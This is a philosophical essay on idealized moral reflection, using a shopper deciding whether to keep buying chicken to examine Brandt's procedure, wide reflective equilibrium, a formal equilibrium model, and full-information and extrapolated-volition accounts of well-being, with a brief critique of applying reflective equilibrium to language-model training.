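Brandt's procedure applies to desires, so suppose we test Ana's liking for chicken and have three accurate accounts of the farm that supplies her shop. The first is a four-minute video of a crowded shed, a bird that cannot get up, and another that is still conscious after passing the stunner. The second is a pair of statistics showing that stunning fails for one bird in a hundred on this farm and that three in a hundred are lame. In the third, the farmer says that she walks the shed twice a day, kills the lame birds quickly,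 and worries about her loan. She also describes long quiet nights and the smell of ammonia.

If Ana watches the video every day before lunch, she may be unable to eat chicken after a week but be eating it again after a month, because she has got used to the footage. Her desire would then fail the test after a week and pass it after a month. The statistic might not affect her desire, however often she reads it. After an hour with the farmer, she might like chicken slightly more, partly because she likes the farmer. Brandt's exclusions would remove a sad soundtrack from the video and the farmer's remark that her birds are "content", but they would not tell us which account to use.

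The video is the ideal account if the standard is vividness, but it shows only four minutes, which somebody chose, and a chicken on a farm like this one lives for about six weeks, or some 60,000 minutes. If the standard is accuracy, we could pick the clips at random. Ana would then see about 99 birds stunned properly for each one that was not, along with a lot of eating and dozing. She would learn how common each thing is from the statistic and what it looks like from the clips. The farmer would tell her what the camera misses, such as the ammonia, and what she does when the shop orders fewer birds. Ana should also get this kind of account of the lunch she enjoys, and of the dinner of a family that can afford little else.

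We can check whether the presentation has informed Ana, without knowing what she ought to conclude, by asking her afterwards to estimate how many birds in a hundred are lame and how often stunning fails. If the video leads her to say thirty are lame and that is wrong, it has misinformed her, even if every frame is real. She should see the material again only while her answers are still improving, and it would be worth asking about her desire a month later as well as on the day.

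Even if the clips are drawn by lot, someone must still choose how to weight the moments of a bird's life, and no check of this sort can make that choice. A lottery over minutes weights each minute equally, so a few seconds of agony at the end get almost no weight beside weeks of dozing. Someone who thinks the worst moments matter far more than their length suggests would call that sample misleading and want every showing to include the slaughter. Someone who cares about how the life goes as a whole would object to that. Neither sample is neutral, though Ana could watch both, knowing how each was drawn.

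## Deciding how many moral arguments and theories to supply

Brandt's procedure contains no moral arguments, so Ana's judgments may still conflict after she has watched every clip and memorized every figure. To decide which to revise, she could use reflective equilibrium, which compares her judgments with general moral principles. John Rawls considered how much the number of principles matters when he introduced the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

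### Rawls's two versions

In section 9 of the book, Rawls asks what we should show someone who is looking for principles that describe their sense of justice. We could show them only principles that more or less match their existing judgments. They would then make minor corrections, which Rawls calls the "smoothing out of certain irregularities". Or we could show them "all possible descriptions to which one might plausibly conform one's judgments", where a description is a set of principles, along with the philosophical arguments for each. Their sense of justice then "may or may not undergo a radical shift".

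Rawls thought that moral philosophy should aim at the second version. In a 1974 lecture, *The Independence of Moral Theory*, he called the two versions narrow and wide. He preferred the wide one because he wanted to know which principles people would accept after considering other plausible views and weighing the grounds for them. He described this inquiry as "a kind of psychology" that doesn't assume any objective moral truths. This is closer to the endorsement rule discussed earlier for Ana's package than to the reliability rule. Under the endorsement rule, a person needs to see the alternatives because otherwise she hasn't shown that she prefers her own principles to them.

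The lecture's title refers to a further claim, that people can compare moral views without first settling questions about knowledge, meaning or the mind. If Rawls was right, Ana's package should begin with rival moral principles, and she doesn't need to study consciousness before reading them.

### Ana in narrow equilibrium

Suppose someone gives Ana a short list of principles close to her three judgments about suffering, chicken and the standing of animals. One principle forbids inflicting severe suffering on a person for a minor pleasure, and forbids doing so to an animal with one's own hands. It lets her buy chicken, because somebody else does the killing, and it explains why she would be angry with a neighbour who kicked his dog. It doesn't explain why she refused last year to buy eggs from a farm that a newspaper had exposed. She decides she overreacted about the eggs and reaches narrow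 equilibrium by the evening.

Ana now has a tidier statement of what she thought that morning. If she had grown up in a vegetarian household and thought that buying chicken was wrong, she could have found a matching principle just as quickly. Either way, she would end up with a more consistent version of what her family taught her, without learning why someone with the opposite view disagrees.

### Ana in wide equilibrium

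For a wide equilibrium, Ana would see both principles that fit her judgments and principles that don't. One is that equal suffering counts equally, whoever feels it. Another is that we have duties only to beings who can make agreements. A third is that animals count in proportion to their mental capacities, and a fourth is that they have rights that no benefit to people can outweigh. She would read the case for each principle and the objections to it. Counting equal suffering equally implies that the suffering of enough hens outweighs the suffering of a person. Limiting duties to beings who can make agreements would exclude babies. Weighing animals by their mental capacities requires a way to measure those capacities, and strict animal rights would forbid experiments on mice that could save thousands of lives.

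The arguments include thought experiments. For utilitarianism alone, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the cases of a sheriff who frames an innocent man to prevent a riot and a "utility monster" that gets more pleasure out of everything than anyone else, along with several others. A defender may respond to each case by modifying the principle, and the new version attracts new objections.

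Counting arguments would be a bad way to balance this package. Philosophers have attacked utilitarianism for two centuries, partly because it gives definite answers that people can dislike. Vaguer principles are harder to attack, so they have fewer famous counterexamples. If Ana received every published objection, she might conclude that utilitarianism was weaker than its rivals when it had only received more attention.

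Wide equilibrium can also include devices for choosing principles, such as Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will turn out to be. Ana can't use this device to settle whether birds count, because whoever sets it up must first decide whether the choosers could turn out to be hens. Rawls's choosers represent only persons, and he said that his theory left out our duties to animals. Ana's package could include one version with hens and one without, so that she can see what difference that makes.

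Philosophers who accept the wide version still disagree about how much weight Ana's starting judgments should keep. Catherine Elgin presumes in their favour, so Ana would need a reason to drop one. Michael DePaul gives them no special standing once she has other judgments. He also allows for something like a conversion, as when a reader of Marx or Nietzsche becomes convinced of a whole new outlook. The difference matters most when arguments are evenly balanced. Ana would then keep buying chicken on Elgin's view, while on DePaul's nothing would break the tie.

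### Daniels's three sets

Norman Daniels gave the standard account of the wide version in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979). He describes a fit among three sets of beliefs, which are the person's considered moral judgments, moral principles, and background theories. The person sets out several rival groups of principles that fit their considered judgments more or less well. Philosophical arguments bring out the strengths and weaknesses of each group, and Daniels treats these arguments as inferences from the background theories. If the person finds one group more acceptable, they work back and forth until all three sets fit together, and any judgment, principle or theory can be revised along the way.

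Adding the third set may not give the principles more support, even if it seems to. Suppose Ana defends her view that animals matter less with the theory that birds barely feel pain. When asked why she believes the theory, she says that if birds felt much pain, the way people treat them would be monstrous, and it obviously isn't. The theory gives her view no extra support, because she derived it from the judgment it was supposed to support.

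Daniels therefore requires that background theories support the principles "on grounds to some degree independent" of how well the principles match the judgments in (a). Without this, he argues, the person gains nothing over a narrow equilibrium. Ana's theory about birds would qualify if it rested on evidence about birds. For instance, T. C. Danbury and colleagues (2000) found that lame chickens ate more of a feed containing a painkiller than chickens that weren't lame. This finding counts against her theory and doesn't depend on anyone's moral views about what to eat.

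Background theories can rest partly on moral judgments, provided that many of these differ from the judgments the theories are used to test. Ana may be certain that a man with a severe intellectual disability matters as much as she does, although he can't make agreements or reason about duties. A theory of moral standing that explains this judgment would probably base standing on the capacity to suffer or to have a life that goes well or badly. The theory would then bear on hens, although its support would come from a judgment unrelated to eating chicken. She could still resist extending standing to hens, for instance by arguing that the man has it because members of his species can normally make agreements, but she would have to defend that reply.

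Some philosophers think the requirement is unnecessary or harmful. D. W. Haslett objected that it encourages people to withhold some of their judgments from the principles and save them for background theories. Carl Knight replied that a judgment that supports the principles counts in (a) whether or not the person lists it there. DePaul thinks that anyone who invented background theories to suit their judgments would not be following the method. That is true of deliberate cheating, but Ana could easily form her theory about birds without noticing where it came from. Daniels draws a comparison with science, where a generalization may fit every observation by accident, and scientists detect this by checking it against theories that have other support. DePaul answers that testing the principles on enough cases would also expose the accident, and there is no reason not to use both tests.

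Someone assembling a package can best apply the requirement by labeling each theory with the evidence and moral judgments it rests on. If three theories of moral standing all rest mainly on the conviction that babies matter, Ana should treat them as one line of support.

The same concern applies to philosophers' moral judgments about cases, since their principles may already have shaped their reactions. Alice Baderin suggests using the public's judgments about particular cases instead, because most people hold no systematic theory. For a study of disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory in response. Ana's package could likewise report what slaughterhouse workers, small farmers and lifelong vegetarians think about particular cases, which might include some she had never considered. But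 if she adopted one of their judgments only because many people held it, she would not be adjusting her own views to fit one another.

### Whether width makes the starting judgments credible

The main argument for a wide package is that it can free people from parochial views. Given a narrow package, someone in a society that accepts slavery could find principles that match their judgments about slaves and feel no tension, and nothing in the package would lead them to question those judgments. A wide package would include the rival view that slaves have the same claims as their owners, the arguments for it, and evidence against whatever theory of human difference they relied on. This doesn't guarantee that they would change their mind.

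Brandt thought that considering more moral arguments and theories could not repair reflective equilibrium. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, he objected that people's confidence in a moral judgment does not indicate how likely it is to be right. A novelist can make every detail of an invented town consistent, but the town still does not exist. If Ana's starting judgments have no credibility, then fitting them to principles and theories gives her a larger set of consistent beliefs but no more reason to think they are true.

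Daniels answered that this objection gets its force from a comparison with scientific observation. We trust what people report seeing partly because we can explain how eyes and instruments work, but scientists could explain that only after they had developed a good deal of science. Daniels thought moral theory would have to develop much further before we could reasonably demand a similar explanation for moral judgments. He also stressed that wide equilibrium doesn't treat initial judgments as fixed. The background theories may include psychological accounts of how people come to hold their moral views, and these accounts can discredit some of those views.

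This reply shows that Brandt had not refuted the method, but it doesn't show that Ana's judgments are credible. It leaves us waiting for an explanation that may never come. I think Brandt's objection is stronger against any claim that Ana has found the truth because all her beliefs now fit together than it is as a reason to prefer his own procedure. His procedure excludes moral judgments, which leaves Ana with no way to choose among three judgments that the facts have brought into conflict. If, like Rawls, we only want to know what she would accept after seeing the alternatives, her starting judgments don't need to be reliable.

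Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made a similar point in 2010 with a more extreme case. Suppose that someone who is calm, well informed and has nothing to gain holds the considered judgment that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. He could apply the method without error and keep this judgment, yet it still seems unreasonable for him to believe it. Kelly and McGrath conclude that the method needs better starting points than sincere and careful opinions. A stricter filter would admit only judgments that the person is justified in holding.

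Defenders usually reply that such a filter decides too much in advance. To exclude the random killer's judgment, we need a standard for which moral judgments are justified, and that standard might conflict with the theories people would accept after considering everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the killer to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, who can follow every procedure and still reach absurd conclusions, which doesn't discredit the procedures. T. M. Scanlon adds that we need not regard everyone who has carefully reached equilibrium as justified. We can look for the step where their reflection diverged from ours and ask who made the better decision there.

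Kelly and McGrath are right that more arguments won't help with a judgment that no argument can shift. The random killer could receive the widest package of arguments and keep the same judgment. A wide package helps people who would change their minds if they knew the alternatives, and most people with parochial views are probably more like them than like the killer. Strict filtering would also cause problems in ordinary cases. Someone checking whether Ana's starting judgments were justified might delete the one about chicken, or the one about suffering, leaving her little to reflect on.

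Rawls proposed a much milder filter, which leaves out judgments that people make with hesitation. Even this could remove something valuable. The Encyclopedia describes someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint attraction to equality. If the filter excludes that faint judgment, no principle of equality will ever connect with anything he believes. Ana might similarly have a vague sense that a bird's suffering matters for its own sake. Joseph Raz argued that low confidence makes a judgment more likely to be rejected during reflection, but doesn't justify excluding it at the start. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* also defends the method without Rawls's filter, and against critics who want a stronger one. Omitting the filter seems right for a wide package, because a hesitant judgment may be what allows someone to take an unfamiliar theory seriously.

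Peter Singer raised a different complaint, that a method which admits every argument, including arguments about method, is "close to vacuous". Scanlon accepts most of this, but points out that the method still forbids treating any class of judgments as justified in advance or leaving any class out. So whoever assembles Ana's package can't omit the agreement view because they find it heartless. But the method gives no guidance on what to omit when something must be left out, and there Singer's complaint is fair.

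### A model of the adjustments

Discussions of reflective equilibrium are usually vague about how much one argument can change. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model that lets us calculate this. The model contains a pool of sentences about a topic, their negations, and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences, called its principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

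Three scores between 0 and 1 measure how good a combination is. Account measures how closely the theory's content matches the commitments. Systematicity rewards theories that derive a lot from few principles. Faithfulness measures how many of the person's original commitments survive. If *n* is the number of sentences in the pool, counting each sentence and its negation as one, the scores are:

account = 1 − (*m* / *n*)²

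systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / size of content)²

faithfulness = 1 − (*l* / *n*)²

Here *m* is a count of mismatches, with 1 added for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply and 0.3 for every implication on which the person has no view. *l* is the number of original commitments that she has dropped or reversed. The overall score is a weighted average. In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues weight account at 0.35, systematicity at 0.55 and faithfulness at 0.10.

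The person starts with her original commitments and picks the theory that scores highest given them. She then picks the commitments that score highest given that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The score can't fall at any step, so the process always ends. When Beisbart and colleagues ran it on one set of arguments, starting from 500 random sets of commitments, 95% of the end points had the highest score available.

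One of their examples has seven sentences with no particular subject, and we can give them one. Two of the sentences are candidate principles, the first that we have duties only to beings who can make agreements, and the second that equal suffering counts equally whoever feels it. Ana begins with no view on either principle but accepts the other five sentences. These appear below with what each principle implies about them, given the facts about farms.

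| Ana's starting commitment | Agreement principle | Equal-suffering principle |
|---|---|---|
| Animals matter less than people | Implies it | No implication |
| Buying factory-farmed chicken is permissible | Implies it | Contradicts it |
| Causing a person severe suffering for a minor pleasure is wrong | Implies it | Implies it |
| A bird's suffering matters for its own sake | Contradicts it | Implies it |
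| Tormenting a cat for fun is wrong | No implication | Implies it |

Suppose Ana adopts the agreement principle and accepts exactly what follows from it. Her theory matches her commitments perfectly, so account is 1, and systematicity is 1 because she has a single principle. She has reversed her view about birds and dropped her view about cats, so faithfulness is 1 − (2/7)², or about 0.918. Her overall score is 0.35 + 0.55 + 0.0918, or about 0.992. If she adopts the equal-suffering principle instead, she reverses her view about chicken and drops her view that animals matter less. She again loses two commitments, so the score is the same. She could keep a lost commitment as an unexplained extra, but the drop in account would outweigh the gain in faithfulness. The model breaks the tie at random, so whether she keeps buying chicken depends on chance.

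Suppose Ana's package also includes the argument that people can suffer in ways that hens can't, such as dreading next year or grieving for a lost career, so even someone who counts equal suffering equally should agree that animals matter less than people. The equal-suffering principle now implies the first row of the table, and Ana has to give up only her judgment about chicken to adopt it. Its faithfulness rises to 1 − (1/7)², or about 0.980, and its overall score to 0.998. The agreement principle still scores 0.992, so Ana adopts the equal-suffering principle and concludes that buying the chicken is wrong.

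Suppose Ana had instead received Kant's argument that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. On this argument, tormenting a cat is wrong even if we have no duties to cats. The agreement principle now implies the judgment in the last row and scores 0.998, while the equal-suffering principle stays at 0.992, so Ana keeps buying chicken. If she receives both arguments, the principles tie again. Each argument alone determines her conclusion about chicken, though neither mentions it.

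The example is extreme, because it began with an exact tie, and Ana might not notice a difference of 0.006 in real life. But it shows why the size of a package is a poor measure of its fairness. Two arguments gave the same balance as none, while one argument produced a definite verdict for whichever side it supported.

### Limits of the model

The weights also affect the result. Suppose Ana gets only the argument about human suffering, but we swap the weights so that faithfulness counts for 0.35 and account for 0.10. She still adopts the equal-suffering principle, but she now scores higher by continuing to accept that buying chicken is permissible, which contradicts her theory. Beisbart and colleagues would not call this an equilibrium, since they also require the theory and commitments to be consistent with each other. They point out that Brandt's charge that the method is too conservative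 can't be assessed until someone specifies how much faithfulness counts.

Some features of the scoring are hard to accept. It treats dropping a commitment and reversing it as equally unfaithful. If Ana read an argument that the agreement principle makes it permissible to torment cats, the scores of the two final positions would still tie. Most people would mind this implication far more than a principle that had no bearing on cats. Any theory with one principle also gets the highest score for systematicity, even if almost nothing follows from it. And the model gives all commitments the same strength, so Ana's certainty about causing suffering counts no more than her passing thought about birds. Beisbart and colleagues say weights for commitments would be easy to add.

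They call it a model of narrow equilibrium because it contains only commitments and a theory. Background theories can be added in two ways. The list can include arguments that are valid only if a certain background theory is true, as in Ana's case, where the equal-suffering principle implies that buying chicken is wrong only given facts about farms. Or the model can include a fixed theory that nothing else may contradict. In both cases the background theories stay fixed while the rest changes. Daniels allowed the person to revise them, and a reflector who can't depends more on whoever wrote the list.

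### Whether people with the same arguments agree

If a wide package led everyone to the same conclusions, it would matter less who chose its contents. Later simulations with the same model tested whether different starting positions led to the same conclusions. They ran a pair of random starting positions on each of 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, and kept only the cases that ended in the strictest kind of equilibrium, where the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. About 77% of the remaining starting positions led to a single equilibrium, while the others could lead to more than one, depending on how the model broke ties. When both positions in a pair led to a single equilibrium, it was the same one in about 27% of cases.

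Compatibility, a weaker kind of agreement, was more common. Two people's views are compatible if one person could hold all of them without contradiction. Among the pairs that reached equilibrium, the share with compatible views rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. The preference for systematic theories probably explains much of the increase, because it leaves fewer theories to choose from.

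Another set of runs started from every possible position on each of 30 sets of arguments. In the median case, 870 starting positions reached the strictest kind of equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different equilibria. Reflection therefore removed most of the original variety, but in all 30 cases, every sentence in the pool was accepted in some equilibrium and denied in another. If Ana's question were about one of those sentences, some starting positions would lead her to approve of buying chicken and others to disapprove, even with the same arguments.

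We shouldn't read these percentages as forecasts about people, because the arguments and starting positions were random, the pools had only seven sentences, and the simulated people never spoke to one another. People who share a culture start with more in common than random positions, and people who talk may notice a disagreement and reconsider their reasons. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared the original model with three variants under a much wider range of conditions. They found that results depended heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences, and declined to draw a general conclusion about which variant performs best.

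*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a separate model of a whole community. Every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but the community rarely settled on just a few. This is compatible with the other results, since pairs of people can move closer together while a large group remains divided. Both models count against Yudkowsky's hope that people's extrapolated wishes would largely agree, at least if the agreement is supposed to come from everyone hearing the same arguments.

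In Ana's package, I would therefore include every serious rival to her own principles before adding a second argument for any of them. Each rival should come with its best supporting argument and its hardest objection, so that views aren't put at a disadvantage by having been studied more. Each should also come with an attempt to connect it with the judgments she starts from, because the lack of such a connection decided the outcome in the worked example. Someone must still judge which rivals are serious and which arguments are best, and two careful editors could disagree.

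### Training language models as a search for equilibrium

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* matches each part of Daniels's account with something developers use to train language models. The raw text a model first learns from corresponds to people's unfiltered moral reactions. The example answers people select and their rankings of a model's answers correspond to considered judgments. The principles in a developer's written "constitution" and the tendencies the model acquires correspond to moral principles. Ethical theories, law and psychology are among the background theories. Testers who try to provoke bad behaviour correspond to critics who offer counterexamples.

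The comparison fails if developers keep a constitution fixed, so the paper proposes that people reconsider the constitution when a model gives surprising or troubling answers. It also suggests scoring the contradictions among a model's answers, its principles and various ethical theories, with a human review when contradictions persist, and having several models with different moral outlooks argue with one another.

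These proposals are sensible, but the paper reports no test of them. A developer could also improve the contradiction score simply by making the constitution vaguer, since an instruction to "be good" contradicts almost nothing. The account score of Beisbart and colleagues would penalize this, because a vague principle also fails to imply most of the answers people want.

The paper counts constitutions as both principles and background theories. Daniels introduced background theories so that people could test principles against something with independent support, which a constitution can't provide for itself. If the same company writes the constitution, instructs the people who rank the answers and picks the ethical theories, agreement among the constitution, rankings and theories may show little more than that the company is consistent.

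People's rankings are also a weak substitute for considered judgments. Someone can prefer one answer to another in a few seconds without forming a moral judgment, let alone a confident one informed by the relevant facts. The paper accepts that the language model does not do the reflecting. It says that the designers carry out the genuine critique, while the model's coherence is only behavioural. It still suggests that the justification people gain by reflecting well might carry over to a training process with the same structure. Kelly and McGrath's objection is especially strong here, because a process can bring a model's behaviour into line with poor rankings as easily as with good ones.

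A developer who wanted the comparison to hold would need material it had not produced itself, such as evidence of what happened to people who followed the model's advice, case judgments from people who had never read the constitution, and arguments from the constitution's critics. The developer would also have to be willing to change the constitution in response, including the parts it was most confident about.

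## Whether a reflector can be given everything

If Ana could have every fact and every argument, nobody would need to judge which rival principles are serious or which arguments for them are best. Arbital's version of extrapolated volition takes this route. The plan fails if there is no definite collection of all facts and arguments, if no mind could take that collection in, or if a mind that took it in would no longer speak for Ana.

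### Whether "everything" is a definite collection

A collection is well defined if every candidate either belongs to it or doesn't, even if nobody can list the members. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls questioned whether the idea of all plausible principles and all philosophically relevant arguments is well defined.

One difficulty is that arguments are very easy to make. Someone can take the argument that buying chicken is wrong because it pays for severe suffering, add an irrelevant premise about the price of lentils, then add another about the price of beans, and each addition produces a new valid argument. To stop this, someone has to decide when two arguments count as the same and which ones Ana should consider, but giving her everything was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary.

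Patrick Grim argued in *There Is No Set of All Truths* (1984) that no collection could contain every truth. Georg Cantor had proved that any collection, even an infinite one, allows more selections from its members than it has members. Four truths, for example, allow sixteen selections, counting the empty one and the complete one. For each selection there is a separate truth about what it includes, so there are always more truths than the collection holds. Grim's argument matters for Firth's observer, who knows every non-ethical fact. It matters much less for a package of facts about one person's choices, because the truths left over are no use to Ana.

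The reflector can be given everything except the conclusion that Ana's fully informed self would reach. If the package included that conclusion, the reflector could read it without reflecting. On theories where the conclusion settles what is good for Ana, there is also no conclusion to report until the reflector has reached one without that help.

Rawls's fallback was to study the conceptions of justice known from the tradition of moral philosophy, along with any others that occur to us. Someone could write this list for Ana, but its contents would depend on when she lives. A European reader in 1750 could have found Porphyry's ancient defence of vegetarianism, but not Jeremy Bentham's remark, published in 1789, that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer. The clause about other conceptions that occur to us is meant to help, but a reader has no way of knowing which ideas have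 not yet occurred to anyone.

### Learning what a life would be like

Suppose the reflector needs only the facts that bear on what is good for Ana. These include what each of her possible lives would be like. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that no reflector could learn this in the way the theory needs.

The simplest way to inform the reflector is to give her reports. She could read that people who give up chicken miss it for three months and then stop thinking about it. Sobel holds that a person can evaluate some lives only after experiencing them, so reports of any length would leave the reflector partly ignorant.

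She might instead live the lives one after another and remember each of them, but earlier lives would affect later ones. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, gives the example of someone whose possible lives all include 1963. The news of President Kennedy's assassination would shock her only in the first life. Similarly, Ana could not find out what it is like to have been a vegetarian from birth if she remembered the taste of roast chicken from a previous life. Living all the lives at once would be no better, since a hermit's life would hardly be lonely for someone who was also living in a crowded house.

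Sobel thinks the most plausible model involves forgetting. The reflector lives one life, loses her memory of it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson discuss his objections to this model in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013). Suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the person who remembers may judge it by standards she didn't have at the time. She may also go insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to Ana would stay sane.

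Even if the memories return safely, Sobel sees two further problems. People's outlooks change, so there would be a different fully informed Ana for each moment of her life, and these Anas could disagree. A reflector used to an almost perfect existence might also decide that the actual Ana would be better off dead, just as some people might say they would be better off dead if they had a severe brain injury. That judgment would reflect how much better the reflector's existence is than Ana's, and would be very little evidence about whether Ana's life is worth living.

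The forgetting model is even less promising for a hen's life. To live as a hen, Ana would have to lose her language and most of her ability to compare things. When she recovered them, she would remember the shed with a human's understanding of what it was for.

Campbell defends the forgetting model for the narrower purpose of ranking lives by how satisfying they feel from the inside. The reflector enters a life, forgets who she is while she lives it, and afterwards recalls it as vividly as a dream. She then compares the lives in pairs, giving a life two points for each comparison it wins and one for each that is too close to call. Suppose she can't separate X from Y, or Y from Z, but is sure that X is better than Z. X then scores three points, Y two and Z one, which is a sensible order despite the close calls.

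This method ranks lives only by satisfaction. Campbell accepts that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and that the person might not want it even after experiencing it. So Ana cannot learn from the ranking what to value. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no decisions produce 1,024 possible lives and 523,776 pairs.

### Perspectives that don't combine

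Connie Rosati doubts that any single person could appreciate all the lives. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) begins with choices such as the one between a religious and a secular life, where the life we choose changes what we value. In a review of the article, Norlin (1995) contrasts such choices with choosing between ice creams. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't give anyone new tastes, but choosing a life of sympathetic attention to others over one of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate both lives fully, the reflector would have to change so completely between them that she had no settled character, and so no basis for preferring either.

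Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such a reflector leads to difficulties, not that one is impossible. Real people can also do part of what Rosati describes. A woman who lost her faith at forty can often say what prayer meant to her at twenty, and her account may be good enough to help someone else choose. Rosati's argument is convincing against a reflector who appreciates every life perfectly, but not against one who appreciates several lives fairly well.

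In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what they could not have learned without it, such as the taste of a new fruit, and personally transformative if it substantially changes what they most want or how they see themselves. Having a child can be both. Paul argues that people usually choose whether to have such experiences by imagining how each outcome would feel, and that they can't do this for a kind of experience they have never had. They could rely on statistics or other people's advice instead, but she thinks the choice would then not be authentically theirs.

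Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, replies that people deciding whether to have a child already know a great deal. They have met children and parents, they know roughly what tiredness and affection feel like, and they can consider money and duty. They lack only the knowledge of exactly what being a parent feels like. Paul seems to accept that someone can rationally prefer not to be mauled by a shark without having experienced it, and Friedman asks why not knowing the exact feeling should matter so much more in the other cases. Her point applies to the sheds because Ana, who has never had a hen's broken leg, knows enough about pain to have an informed view of whether it is bad.

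Theorists can avoid Paul's problem by stipulating that the reflector has already had the experience. But if the experience is personally transformative, it may change the reflector's values. After a year of raising hens, Ana would know what it is like to look after them, and she might also love them. Nobody can give her the knowledge while keeping her attitude to hens as it was. This matters for any theory that assumes we can give a person information without changing anything else about her.

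### What a bounded reflector could compare

Even if Ana only read arguments, she would run out of time. She has 150 hours, and reading a thousand arguments at ten minutes each takes about 167. She also needs to know how the arguments bear on one another. In the earlier worked example, either of two arguments alone decided her view of chicken, but both together left her undecided. A thousand arguments form 499,500 pairs, and comparing them at ten minutes a pair would take 83,250 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. In 150 hours, she could compare every pair among only 42 arguments.

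Most pairs of arguments are probably unrelated, and the reflector could dismiss those quickly. But with a thousand arguments, spending just five seconds on each pair would still take four months of full-time work. Some arguments also matter only when three are considered together. A thousand arguments form about 166 million groups of three, and spending ten minutes on each group would take about 13,300 working years.

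A faster mind would face another obstacle, because fitting everything together is hard even for a computer. Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt showed this in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1998). They start with a set of claims, some pairs of which support each other and some of which conflict, and give each link a weight. The person then accepts or rejects each claim. A supporting link is satisfied if both claims are accepted or both are rejected, and a conflicting link is satisfied if one is accepted and the other rejected. The most coherent view is the one with the greatest total weight of satisfied links.

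With 20 claims there are about a million ways to sort them, and each extra claim doubles the number. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the best sorting is NP-hard. No known method finds it in every case without the time growing explosively as claims are added, and most computer scientists think none exists. But the best sorting can still be easy to find for some sets of claims, and Ana's may be one of them.

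### A reflector the size of a galaxy

We could imagine a reflector without these limits. Suppose Ana's mind grows whenever it needs more room, until it fills a computer the size of a galaxy and holds everything that could bear on her question. The actual Ana asks it whether she should keep buying chicken.

The reflector replies that the question disappears for anyone who grasps two ideas that no human language can express. It wants the farmland covered with a very slowly changing lattice of salt crystals. Nothing in the lattice is conscious. When Ana asks why this would be good, the reflector says that the nearest thing in her experience is the feeling of having kept a promise, and that the comparison is poor. It is certain that she would agree if she had learned what it has.

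The reflector is right about that, because it is what Ana would become by learning those things. But Ana can't tell whether it has discovered something wonderful or lost touch with everything she cares about. If its approval is what makes the lattice good for her, she has nothing to check that approval against, just as nobody could check Enoch's watch if its reading determined the time. She could in principle ask to have her values held fixed while her knowledge grew, but people don't have a separate, finished list of values to protect, and the point of imagining the reflector was to find out what should be on that list.

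If a hen's mind were enlarged in the same way, until it understood property law and population genetics, few people would ask it whether ordinary hens would like the shed door open. They would watch the hens instead. Unlike a hen, Ana can follow arguments, change her mind for reasons, and want to know more than she does. These abilities make it sensible for her to defer to a version of herself who has read for another year, but not obviously to something that differs from her far more than she differs from a hen.

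Rosati also argues that what is good for someone must connect with what that person cares about. In Norlin's illustration, a blunt man keeps pointing out his friends' faults. His reflector needs empathy to understand how they feel, and might therefore want him to stop. If the man himself has no empathy, the reflector's wish may mean nothing to him. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them craves it.

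Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that becoming fully informed changes a person for the better. This is plausible for the blunt man, who would probably have more friends. But the reply has the same circularity that Shemmer found in requiring the informed self to be benevolent, so defenders of full-information accounts need some other reason to call the changes improvements.

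Sobel's own diagnosis, which Murphy quotes, is that idealization removes limits that help shape how people value things. For example, Ana looks forward to lunch with her sister partly because they can't meet often and won't live forever. A mind that could replay the lunch a billion times, with every variation, might find it hard to see why she arranged her week around it.

### Settling for an approximation

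One reply is that a reflector doesn't always need to be perfect. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that philosophers like Railton are defining what is good for a person, and a definition should be right in every case. Yudkowsky wants a method for an AI to find out roughly what people value, which can be useful even if it makes some mistakes.

In *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of Sobel's argument, Gwern thinks that the argument depends on requiring the reflector never to err. Without that requirement, she can have incomplete information and still be worth consulting. One reader of the outline says that Alice, who spends a day with a good book, plainly has a better life than Bob, whom angry baboons beat up all day. Another suggests that some lives may have no definite ranking, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. These points seem right. Sobel's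 difficulties are most serious for lives that are close in value or very different in kind, and many real choices don't involve such lives.

An approximation still needs a defined target. A reply under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, whose writer calls himself Eliezer and is presumably Yudkowsky, gives chess as an example. No computer can work out perfect play, but the rules define it exactly, so programmers can try to get closer to it. In Ana's case, "all the arguments" has no such definition. Nobody can say whether a package of 42 arguments comes close to including everything without knowing what the rest would have added.

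A method can also come close to the best possible score and still give the wrong answer. Thagard and Verbeurgt describe a method that always reaches at least 87.8% of the best possible coherence score. But in the worked example with Ana's principles, which used a different scoring system, opposite verdicts on buying chicken had almost the same score, so a guarantee of this kind would be compatible with either verdict.

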